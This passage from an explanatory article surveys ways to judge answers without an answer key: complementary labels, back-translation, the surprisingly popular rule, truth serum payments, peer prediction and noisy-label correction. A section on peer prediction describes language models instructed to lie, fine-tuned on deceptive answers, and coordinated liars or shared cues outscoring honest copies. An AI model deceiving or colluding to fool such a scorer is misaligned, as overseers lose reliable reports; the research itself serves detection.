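which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being caught, so if the specialists catch 100 wrong answers among 1,000, probably about 300 are wrong in total.

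A complementary label, which rules out one wrong answer, is less informative than an ordinary label, which identifies the right one. The organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels for each ordinary label to estimate accuracy equally precisely, where K is the number of answer options and A is the accuracy being estimated. That is about 3.9 when K is 4 and A is 0.7, and 71 when K is 16 and A is 0.2.

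The yes answers make up for some of this. If the organiser asks 1,000 four-option questions, about 250 will get a yes and 750 a no. Yin and colleagues average the estimates from the two groups, giving more weight to the more precise one. At an accuracy of 0.7, the 1,000 answers are worth about 440 ordinary labels. The organiser can get a fairly precise estimate even though no specialist could have answered all the questions.

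### Tests in medicine and finance

Yin and colleagues tested the method on language models that sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and Japanese financial reports by industry. In the table, each estimate of the model's accuracy has its average standard error in brackets, in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary labels only | Complementary labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (dataset of 496) | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
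| Financial reports (dataset of 3,269) | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

The method worked well on the medical abstracts. The smaller financial dataset had 16 industries and the model was usually wrong, so the complementary labels were nearly useless on their own, as the formula predicts. They still made the combined estimate slightly more precise.

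No specialist took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known right answers, so every rejection was correct. The tests confirm the arithmetic but do not show how accurately doctors or financial analysts would reject answers.

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. The programs ADAS and AFlow search for better workflows (sequences of steps and prompts for a language model) and normally score each one against an answer key. Yin and colleagues instead scored the workflows by q in some runs and by the accuracy estimated from q in others. The table gives the accuracy of the workflows that the programs selected.

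| Task | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by estimated accuracy | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Competition maths | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Yin and colleagues report that both programs outperformed hand-designed workflows on all three tasks, counting the better of the two scores for each program and task. The differences between the two scores more likely come from chance, or from how the search programs use the size of a score, than from the larger variance of the estimated accuracy, which is Yin and colleagues' explanation. The formula is linear, so it ranks any set of workflows in the same order as q and magnifies real differences as much as noise.

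The programs chose GPQA workflows using 88 questions. With one complementary label per question, the standard error of a workflow's estimated accuracy would be about 12 percentage points, so chance could easily affect the results. The results are encouraging, but choosing the better score afterwards makes the improvement look more reliable than it is.

### When a specialist rules out the right answer

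Suppose that 5% of the rejections are wrong, so that the specialist has ruled out the true answer, and that this is equally likely whether the AI system was right or wrong. With four options and a true accuracy of 0.7, the system avoids a correct rejection 90% of the time. It avoids a wrong rejection only when its own answer is wrong, which is 30% of the time. So

q = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87,

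and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.87 − 2, or 0.61 instead of 0.70. More labels would only make the organiser more confident of the wrong figure.

A 5% error rate may be realistic for specialists, even though most of their rejections are easy. Three questions in four go to someone whose field does not contain the answer, so for 5% of all rejections to be wrong, the right specialist has to miss about 16% of the cases in her field. A cardiologist might well miss that many if the cases are difficult enough.

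The errors may also be related to the system's. A heart condition that looks like a lung disease could mislead both the cardiologist, who rules out the heart, and the AI system, which says "lung". The system's answer then counts in its favour because it avoids the ruled-out option. The estimate would rise to 0.75 if all of the wrong rejections fell on questions that the system got wrong, and drop to 0.55 if they all fell on questions that it got right. The organiser cannot tell which is happening from the rejections alone, and would need some cases with known diagnoses.

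The organiser, not the specialist, also has to choose which option to ask about. If specialists could rule out whatever they liked, they might pick absurd options that no AI system would choose. Then q and the estimated accuracy of even a poor system would both be 100%.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and point to existing methods for handling imperfect complementary labels. Their estimate also describes a batch of answers, so a doctor cannot use it to diagnose a particular patient. To diagnose one patient, the organiser could ask every specialist about the same case. If they all judged correctly, exactly one would say yes. A single mistake would produce either no yeses or two, so the organiser would notice it but could not tell who was wrong, because any two rows of the code (the correct answers for two different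 conditions) differ in only two places.

### Judging a translation you cannot read

A doctor who speaks only English may need to give written instructions to a patient who doesn't speak English. A program can translate them, but the doctor cannot read the translation. In back-translation, a second program translates it back into English, and the doctor compares the result with the original instructions.

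Translating the text back into English makes some errors easy to see. If the translation dropped the "not" from "do not take ibuprofen", the back-translation will probably tell the patient to take it. A doctor will also recognise that this error is dangerous and that a change from "rest" to "relax" is not.

But the second program can hide an error. Suppose the doctor writes "bring a stool sample" and the Spanish translation uses *taburete*, a stool for sitting on. The program may turn *taburete* back into "stool", so the doctor sees her own sentence again. The second program can also introduce an error. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a correct Turkish translation of "she should rest" may come back as "he should rest". Back-translation also doesn't show whether the translation was rude or hard to understand, because the second program may produce smooth English from clumsy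 Spanish.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested back-translation with physicians, who decided whether to show patients translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. The study compared back-translation with quality estimation, in which a program rates the translation. The program's ratings helped physicians rely on good translations and reject bad ones. Back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, which the ratings often missed, so a sensible organiser would provide both.

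Comparing two long texts is tedious, and a reader may overlook a changed number. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) breaks the comparison into questions. A language model writes questions about the original text and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. For the instruction "take two tablets every eight hours and do not drive", the questions might be how many tablets to take, how often to take them, and whether the patient may drive. If the answers to the last question are "no" and "yes", someone who reads only English can see that the problem is in the warning about driving.

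Ki and colleagues developed the method on COVID-19 texts to which they had added errors. They then tested it on real translation errors in biomedical texts, where it agreed with human ratings better than other automatic quality measures did.

The questions can catch only errors that change an answer. If the translation adds a sentence allowing the patient to drink alcohol, questions about the original will probably not mention alcohol. The method also has the weaknesses of back-translation. A question about what sample to bring would get the answer "stool" from both texts, because "stool" is a correct translation of *taburete*. Using an unrelated program to translate back might reduce the risk that both programs make the same mistake, but it would not help in this case.

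### Who can split the question

Redesigning a question still requires an expert, because someone has to know enough to write the easier questions. An organiser who asks about dogs' noses and sizes needs to know what a Saluki looks like. The redesign can still save the expert a great deal of time, since she writes the questions once and non-experts then answer them for thousands of photographs. If no expert understands the work, there may be nobody who can write the questions.

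The answers also have to determine the label. Nose and size are enough to tell four breeds apart, but not forty. In the case of the father who got stuck on a speed bump, a non-expert could confirm that unnecessary obstruction is an offence and that the father had blocked the road. Both answers would support ChatGPT's advice. The useful question was which Act the ticket referred to, but probably only someone who already knew some traffic law would think to ask it.

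Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into multiple-choice ones. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in theirs. This works if the fault lies in exactly one part, but if two parts work correctly on their own and are incompatible, every engineer would truthfully rule out her own. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer rather than the right one, may be ill-defined for problems that can't be made multiple-choice. A research report can reach a wrong conclusion even when every citation is real and every sum is correct, and smaller questions about it, such as whether the evidence supports a particular step, often still require judgment.

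## Can raters' predictions of one another show who is right?

An organiser who cannot break a hard question into easier ones can also ask each rater to predict how others will answer it. Someone who knows an uncommon fact often knows that most people don't, so her prediction can be a sign that she is well informed. The organiser can use this sign without an answer key.

### The surprisingly popular answer

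In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who said no probably knew this. The yes voters expected almost everyone to agree with them, while the no voters expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore forecast many yes votes, and the actual share of yes votes was lower than the average forecast. Prelec and colleagues' rule chooses the answer that is more common than people forecast, which here is no.

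To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is true, so every forecast of the "yes" share lies between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is below the average forecast. The share saying "no" must therefore be above its own average forecast.

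Raters' forecasts of one another's answers can show which answer is right even if only a minority choose it, as long as more raters choose it when it is right than would if it were wrong. Their forecasts of the share who will choose it fall between the shares in those two cases, so the right answer's actual share will exceed the average forecast.

Giving more weight to confident voters would not achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions. The second question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

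| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' forecast of the yes share | 86% | 50% |
| No voters' forecast of the yes share | 71% | 25% |
| Average forecast of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but opposite right answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The forecasts differ because people start with different beliefs about the two cities. In the model, 20 people in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would vote yes if it were not. A yes voter is two-thirds sure that Philadelphia is the capital, so she forecasts that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%, of people will vote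 yes.

The rule also works on a single question, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs the same raters to label many items.

### Capitals, paintings and skin lesions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but this difference could be due to chance.

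The rule did best on state capitals. In three studies, a total of 116 people at MIT and Princeton judged 50 statements that each named a state's largest city as its capital, and the rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority. It also did better than the majority when 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant.

In another study, art professionals and graduate students judged whether 90 modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. Most people know that few works cost that much, so they tend to guess low when unsure. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted their shared knowledge that expensive works are rare once for every person. The professionals knew that others would guess low too, so "expensive" could be surprisingly popular even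 with a minority of the votes. In effect, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The rule helped least with trivia. Prelec and colleagues had 39 Mechanical Turk workers answer 80 questions, chosen so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The rule made only 14% fewer errors than the majority. On 81% of these questions, the average forecast was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. If everyone forecasts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's answer. The workers may have had little idea what other people knew, and the rule can rarely correct a majority without informative forecasts.

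### Mistaken minorities

Suppose none of the respondents had heard of Harrisburg. They would vote the same way whether or not Philadelphia was the capital, so the actual share of yes votes would give no evidence either way. The result would then depend on accidental errors in the forecasts. This rule therefore fails when everyone shares a misconception, as a majority vote does.

A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. Suppose that 10% of people believe the Moon landings were faked. The believers forecast that 30% will say so, and everyone else forecasts 5%. The average forecast is 7.5%, below the actual 10%, so the rule selects "faked" as the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues exclude this case in their proof by assuming that people start from the same beliefs and know how many would give each answer in each possible world. But real people may underestimate how many others hold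 an odd belief. The organiser sees only that an answer was more popular than forecast, and cannot tell whether the minority who gave it are knowledgeable or misguided.

Respondents can also manipulate the result without changing their votes. In the Philadelphia model above, if a fifth of the respondents vote yes but dishonestly forecast that nobody else will, the average forecast falls from 81% to 64%. The actual share of yes votes, 67%, is then higher than the average forecast, so the rule chooses yes.

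### Paying for honest answers

To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that Prelec published in 2004. Everyone gives an answer and forecasts how common each answer will be. The answer earns

ln (actual share of that answer / average forecast share of that answer),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate forecasts, so a rater who pretends to expect no yes votes will lose money.

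With the figures for Philadelphia, "no" earns 0.62 and "yes" earns −0.19. But a yes voter thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so she expects to earn 0.01 by saying yes and −0.55 by saying no. A no voter expects to earn 0.32 by saying no and −0.14 by saying yes. Each rater's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so she expects it to be more common than other people forecast.

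Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means nobody can expect to earn more by lying if everyone else is honest. The organiser can apply the payment rule without knowing what people believed beforehand, but the proof requires that they all started with the same beliefs.

Truth-telling is not the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone who thinks "yes" says "no", everyone who thinks "no" says "yes", and they all swap their forecasts to match. Each answer then has the other's share and forecast, so everyone earns the same as they would by telling the truth, but the surprisingly popular answer changes from "no" to "yes". The organiser cannot detect the swap from the reports, which are as consistent as honest ones. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate such a swap, but the payments give them no reason to undo it.

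### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose peer prediction, a way to pay raters without asking them for forecasts. The organiser uses one rater's report to predict another's, and pays the first rater according to how good the prediction was. Their main example is product reviews.

In their example, half of all products are high quality and give a good experience 85% of the time, while the other half give one 45% of the time. A rater who has had a good experience should estimate a 71% chance that the next person will have one too, while a rater who has had a bad experience should estimate a 54% chance that the next person will have a good one.

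If the organiser paid raters for agreeing with one another, a rater with a bad experience would do best to call it good, because the next report is more likely to be good than bad. Miller and colleagues instead pay the logarithm of the probability that the first report implies for the second. If she honestly reports a bad experience, the organiser puts the chance of a good second report at 54%, and her expected payment is

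0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she claims that it was good, the organiser puts the chance at 71%, but she knows that it is really 54%. Her expected payment is

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

A rater earns more by answering honestly if the next rater is honest too. The organiser can add a constant to every payment so that no rater owes money, and can scale up all the payments to cover a rater's effort or outweigh a bribe.

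The organiser has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people. The organiser can estimate both from past ratings. A rater who disagrees with these estimates may have a reason to lie, so Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state their own beliefs, preferably before they see the product.

They also warn that raters could earn more by colluding. In their example, honest raters earn an average of −0.63. If all of them always report a good experience, the prediction is 71% every time and each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34. No rater would then gain by being the only one to return to honest reports. If they all swapped good and bad in their reports, they would earn less than honest raters in this example, because the organiser knows that good experiences are more common. They would earn the same as honest raters if good and bad experiences were equally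 common and equally reliable signs of quality.

### Which of two experts to believe

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, applies a similar idea to choosing between two experts. Its slides begin with a puzzle about how many turns a circle with a radius of 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with a radius of 3. The correct answer is 4, because going round the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The problem appeared in 1982 in the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

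Suppose Alice answers 4 and expects Bob to answer 3, while Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to do the same. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so the rule ranks her higher. The idea is that someone with more information can reproduce the reasoning of someone with less, but not the reverse.

This works if both are honest, start from the same beliefs, and reason perfectly. If they can gain by winning, Alice could answer at random to make herself impossible to predict, while still predicting Bob honestly. Honesty alone is not enough either, because a man who sincerely believes the answer is 5, and knows that most people say 3, would also beat Bob.

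In Qiu and colleagues' next version, Alice and Bob give only their answers. A third party, Carol, predicts each expert's answer using the other's, and each expert earns more the more their answer helps her. Because Alice now gives only one report, she can no longer be honest in one and dishonest in another.

### Language models as participants

In the paper of the same name, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) give Carol's role to a small language model, the scorer. The larger models that answer the questions are the participants. Each participant in turn is the source, whose answer the method scores, and each of the others in turn is the target. For every pair, the scorer makes two estimates:

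1. It reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers to them, then the new question with the source's answer, and estimates the probability of the target's exact answer.
2. It estimates the same probability without seeing any of the source's answers.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 1% to 3%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability, the score is negative. Computing the score doesn't require judging which answer is right. The method uses the probability of a whole text, so unlike a majority vote, it can handle free-form answers, including several hundred words of reasoning.

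Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and scorers all share the same prior (their beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is), honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It also gives each of them an expected score at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A source cannot increase mutual information by altering its answer without new information. Always giving the same answer reduces it to zero, so always reporting a good experience no longer helps. Swapping the answers one for one leaves it unchanged, so participants who all relabel their answers in the same way can still expect to score as well as if they were honest.

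In the theorem, an honest participant reports its own answer unchanged, even if that answer is wrong. The theorem is therefore about sincerity and does not guarantee accuracy.

By Bayes' rule, the score also stays the same if the source and the target change places, which limits what the theorem can explain. If there are only two participants, an ideal scorer would give them identical scores on every question, even if one was right and the other was lying, so any ranking has to come from the scorer's imperfections. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

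### Different beliefs and large pools

Participants trained on different data will not share a prior. A second theorem allows for this if the participants' and scorers' priors are independent draws from the same population of priors. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and of scorers are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

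Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, L₀ limits how far different priors can disagree about an answer's probability, ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and |A| is the number of possible answers. The reasoning is that a lie designed to fool one scorer or match one participant is unlikely to benefit the liar when the group is large and varied.

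The guarantee requires a very large group. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, it requires about 1,470 participants and as many scorers. If the answers can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method may work with far fewer people. Still, the theorem offers little support for an experiment with four participants and one scorer.

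Qiu and colleagues describe another weakness in their slides. If Alice knows something unrelated to anything the others know, revealing it does not help anyone predict them, so she earns nothing for it. A larger group may help here too, because she can be less sure that nobody else knows it. Qiu and colleagues call both this remedy and the use of large groups against collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

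### Restoring a model's truthfulness

Qiu and colleagues tested the method as a training signal with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They instructed one copy to lie. The scorer had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and all required free-form answers.

They first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any reference answers. As a baseline, they repeated the training with pairs chosen by a language model that rated each answer's quality. This worked less well, even when the rating model had 7 billion parameters.

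Three of the four copies in the training data were honest. Honest copies of one model tend to give similar answers, so the scorer could have given truthful answers higher scores because they were the most common. Qiu and colleagues addressed this in separate evaluations, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families. The method could still tell the honest participants from the deceptive ones, but these evaluations did not involve training.

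### Smaller scorers, better results

The evaluation tests used scorers of 0.135 to 7 billion parameters and participants of up to 27 billion. Peer prediction became better at separating honest answers from deceptive ones as the participants became larger relative to the scorer, and it worked well even when they were more than 100 times as large. Models that rated the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

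Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. Testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out the facts unaided, but a weak juror depends on it, so an honest witness helps a lot and a liar does a lot of harm. The researchers found a similar trend with the model whose arguments had misled the Upwork raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The trend did not hold for every pair of models. The highest success rate in the paired tests, 81%, came from a 7-billion-parameter scorer with 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

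Honesty is easier to test than correctness, because a model can be honest and wrong. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. "Consistency" is another baseline.

| Size of scorer or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
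| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with the 0.5-billion-parameter scorer, but direct rating by the 7-billion-parameter judge did better still. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result are usually low, which could explain why the correlations here are small, but not why some are negative.

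The correlation is stronger for averages over whole subjects, at 0.50 overall. It is about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific subjects.

An organiser therefore has to choose the scorer carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers, in effect a calibration set, and keeping the best. This relies on the chosen scorer also working on questions that nobody can check.

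### Collusion and shared errors

The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, not a group that lies together. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two or three instructed to lie. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the liars scored higher than the honest copies once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, the honest copies stayed ahead with two liars, but results were mixed with three. The liars were not really colluding, because they were told to be false and convincing but not to agree on a particular lie. Agreeing on one would make their answers easier to predict from one another.

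A cue that raters share can have the same effect as a planned lie. Suppose two people compare pairs of research reports and say which is better. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the better report comes first in half of the pairs. Length is unrelated to quality. The scorer knows how often the two raters agree but not how they reach their verdicts.

| What both raters report | How often they agree | Expected score (bits) | How often each is right |
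|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest judgment | 68% | 0.10 | 80% |
| The opposite of their honest judgment | 68% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Always the first report | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always the longer report | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

Two raters who both choose the longer report earn about ten times as much as two who judge honestly. The theorem does not rule this out, because it only covers participants who transform the answer they already have, and these raters use different evidence, namely length. A rater who switched to length while the other stayed honest would earn nothing. But if both start by judging length because it is quicker, neither gains by switching to reading the reports. A scorer that recognised the pattern could predict both verdicts and would pay them nothing, so a weak scorer is a disadvantage here.

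Sincere mistakes can also raise scores when raters share them. In the earlier example of legal citations, three raters were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, an ideal scorer would give them 0.25, 0.22 and 0.12 bits per citation, where each rater's total is the sum of her scores against the other two. When raters 1 and 2 share the faulty guide, they agree more often and their scores rise to 0.49 and 0.46, even though they are no more accurate. Rater 3 still gets 0.12, and could get more by reading the guide too.

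## Can a model learn the truth from wrong labels?

Organisers often collect labels to train a model, and for this purpose each label matters less than the pattern the model learns from all of them. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but systematic mistakes form a pattern that the model can learn instead of the truth. An organiser who knows how raters err can adjust the training to allow for it without finding out which labels are wrong.

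### Correcting the loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which measures how badly its predictions match the labels. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If a model gives a citation a 20% chance of being fake, its loss is 1.61 when the label is "fake" and 0.22 when the label is "real".

The layman from the first section marks 5% of real citations as fake and 70% of fake ones as real. A model trained on his labels learns to predict what he would say. Because he flags only 30% of fakes, the model labels even an obvious fake "real".

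Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how to correct this when the organiser knows the two error rates. Let R be the model's loss if the label is "real" and F its loss if the label is "fake". Let a be the probability that the layman marks a real citation as fake (0.05), and b the probability that he marks a fake one as real (0.70). The organiser replaces the usual loss with

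- [(1 − b)R − aF] / (1 − a − b) = 1.2R − 0.2F, if he marked the citation real
- [(1 − a)F − bR] / (1 − a − b) = 3.8F − 2.8R, if he marked it fake.

He marks 70% of fakes as real and 30% as fake, so the average corrected loss for a fake citation is

0.7 × (1.2R − 0.2F) + 0.3 × (3.8F − 2.8R) = F,

which is what the loss would have been with the correct label. The same calculation for a real citation gives R. With enough labels, training on the corrected loss therefore has the same result as training on the truth.

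Natarajan and colleagues' second method works because errors of this kind only move the threshold between "real" and "fake". A citation that is equally likely to be either has a 17.5% chance of being flagged, halfway between the 5% for real citations and the 30% for fake ones. The model should therefore call a citation fake if the layman would flag it more than 17.5% of the time, instead of 50%. In training, the organiser gives flagged citations about 4.7 times the weight of the others to produce this threshold. On one artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels flipped.

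Correcting for the layman's errors requires more labels. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error, the main term that depends on the amount of data is inversely proportional to 1 − a − b. That is 0.25 here, so the term is four times as large as with perfect labels. The term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the organiser would need about 16 times as many to offset the increase. If a + b equals 1, the layman flags real and fake citations equally often, and his labels carry no information about which are fake.

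### More than two labels

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the correction to any number of labels by using a full confusion matrix. Its backward correction generalises the formula above. Its forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. The model predicts the true label, and the confusion matrix, like the noisy channel in the Hindi decoder, converts this into a prediction of what the rater will report. The loss then compares that prediction with the actual report. If the model gives a citation an 80% chance of being fake, the predicted chance that the layman flags it is 25% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05).

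Backward and forward correction were both tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In the training data, 60% of the trucks were relabelled as cars, 60% of the birds as aeroplanes, 60% of the deer as horses, 60% of the cats as dogs and 60% of the dogs as cats. These wrong labels cut an uncorrected network's accuracy from 90.1% to 53.6%. With the true confusion matrix, backward correction raised it to 74.3% and forward correction to 87.6%, even though most of the images in those five classes were mislabelled.

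Patrini and colleagues can also estimate the matrix without true labels. They train a network on the wrong labels, find the photograph to which it gives the highest probability of being labelled "truck", and assume that the photograph shows a truck. They then use the probabilities the network gives the other labels for that photograph to estimate how often raters call a truck something else. Forward correction with this estimate reached 77.6%. The ten-point loss may be partly because most of the photographs labelled "cat" were dogs, so the one chosen to represent cats was probably a dog. As with the methods that estimate error rates from agreement, the organiser has to assume that raters are usually right.

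The improvement was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures whose labels were unreliable but not deliberately corrupted. Patrini and colleagues estimated its confusion matrix from 50,000 pictures that also had checked labels. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.94% to 69.84%, whereas training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.19%. Training on the million with forward correction and then on the 50,000 gave 80.38%, so the unreliable labels were useful as a supplement. Patrini and colleagues did not try the same sequence without correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

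### Errors that depend on the item

The corrections assume that every fake citation has the same chance of fooling the layman. Suppose instead that two thirds of the fakes are polished and he passes 90% of those, while he passes only 30% of the clumsy ones. His overall rate is still 70%, so the organiser uses the same formula as before. But the average corrected loss for a polished fake is now

0.9 × (1.2R − 0.2F) + 0.1 × (3.8F − 2.8R) = 0.8R + 0.2F,

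which trains the model to give a polished fake an 80% chance of being real. For a clumsy fake the average is 2.6F − 1.6R, which overcorrects. The two mistakes cancel out across all the fakes, but the model can tell polished citations from clumsy ones and learns a different wrong answer for each. More labels make it more certain of both.

If the organiser knew the separate rates, they could correct for each kind of fake, though this would take many labels for the polished ones, where 1 − a − b is only 0.05. But the organiser couldn't work out the rates from the labels, because different rates can produce the same labels. Suppose the layman flags 10% of a batch of similar, polished citations. Perhaps all of them are fake and he catches one in ten. Or perhaps a fifth are fake, and he catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

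*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states the general result that error rates are unidentifiable when they vary freely from item to item. Researchers therefore add assumptions. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several, such as that the error rate is limited or that errors depend on an item's parts. Many researchers keep one matrix for all items. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this assumption standard and says it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary.

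Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested the assumption that labeling errors depend only on a photograph's true class. They had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Then they sorted each class into five groups of similar-looking photographs and compared the workers' error rates across groups. The rates differed far more than they would have if the assumption were true.

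Wei and colleagues then trained networks on three versions of the workers' labels. The "worst" version is artificial, because it has a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. The last column of the table is for labels with random errors that have the same confusion matrix as the workers' labels.

| Labels | Share wrong | No correction | Forward correction | Divide-Mix | No correction, random errors |
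|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three workers | 40.2% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 86.7% |

People's errors did more damage than random ones. Random errors label trucks as "car" regardless of how the trucks look, which leaves little pattern for the network to learn. Workers make that error on trucks that look like cars, so the network can learn that such trucks are cars. Forward correction, which uses a single matrix, undid little of the damage.

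Divide-Mix did much better. It uses two networks to sort the labels into probably right and probably wrong, then treats the photographs in the second group as unlabelled. It needs no confusion matrix, but it depends on wrong labels being inconsistent with the right ones. If everyone called that kind of truck a car, the labels would be consistent and the method would have no basis for flagging them.

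Some of the workers' errors may not have been errors. In a similar set with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label was "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare two answers instead of labelling one. The reward model, which learns to imitate their judgments, gives each answer a score, or reward, that accounts for their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, give the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It says that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

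1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's is higher by 1, it is 73%.

In this model, raters make mistakes but prefer the better answer more often than not. But if 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain right one, the reward model will score the wrong answer about 0.41 higher, and asking more raters will only make that estimate more precise.

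The simplest remedy is to account for a fixed error rate in the training loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper assumes that some share of the preferences are randomly reversed and corrects the loss so that the effect of these reversals averages out.

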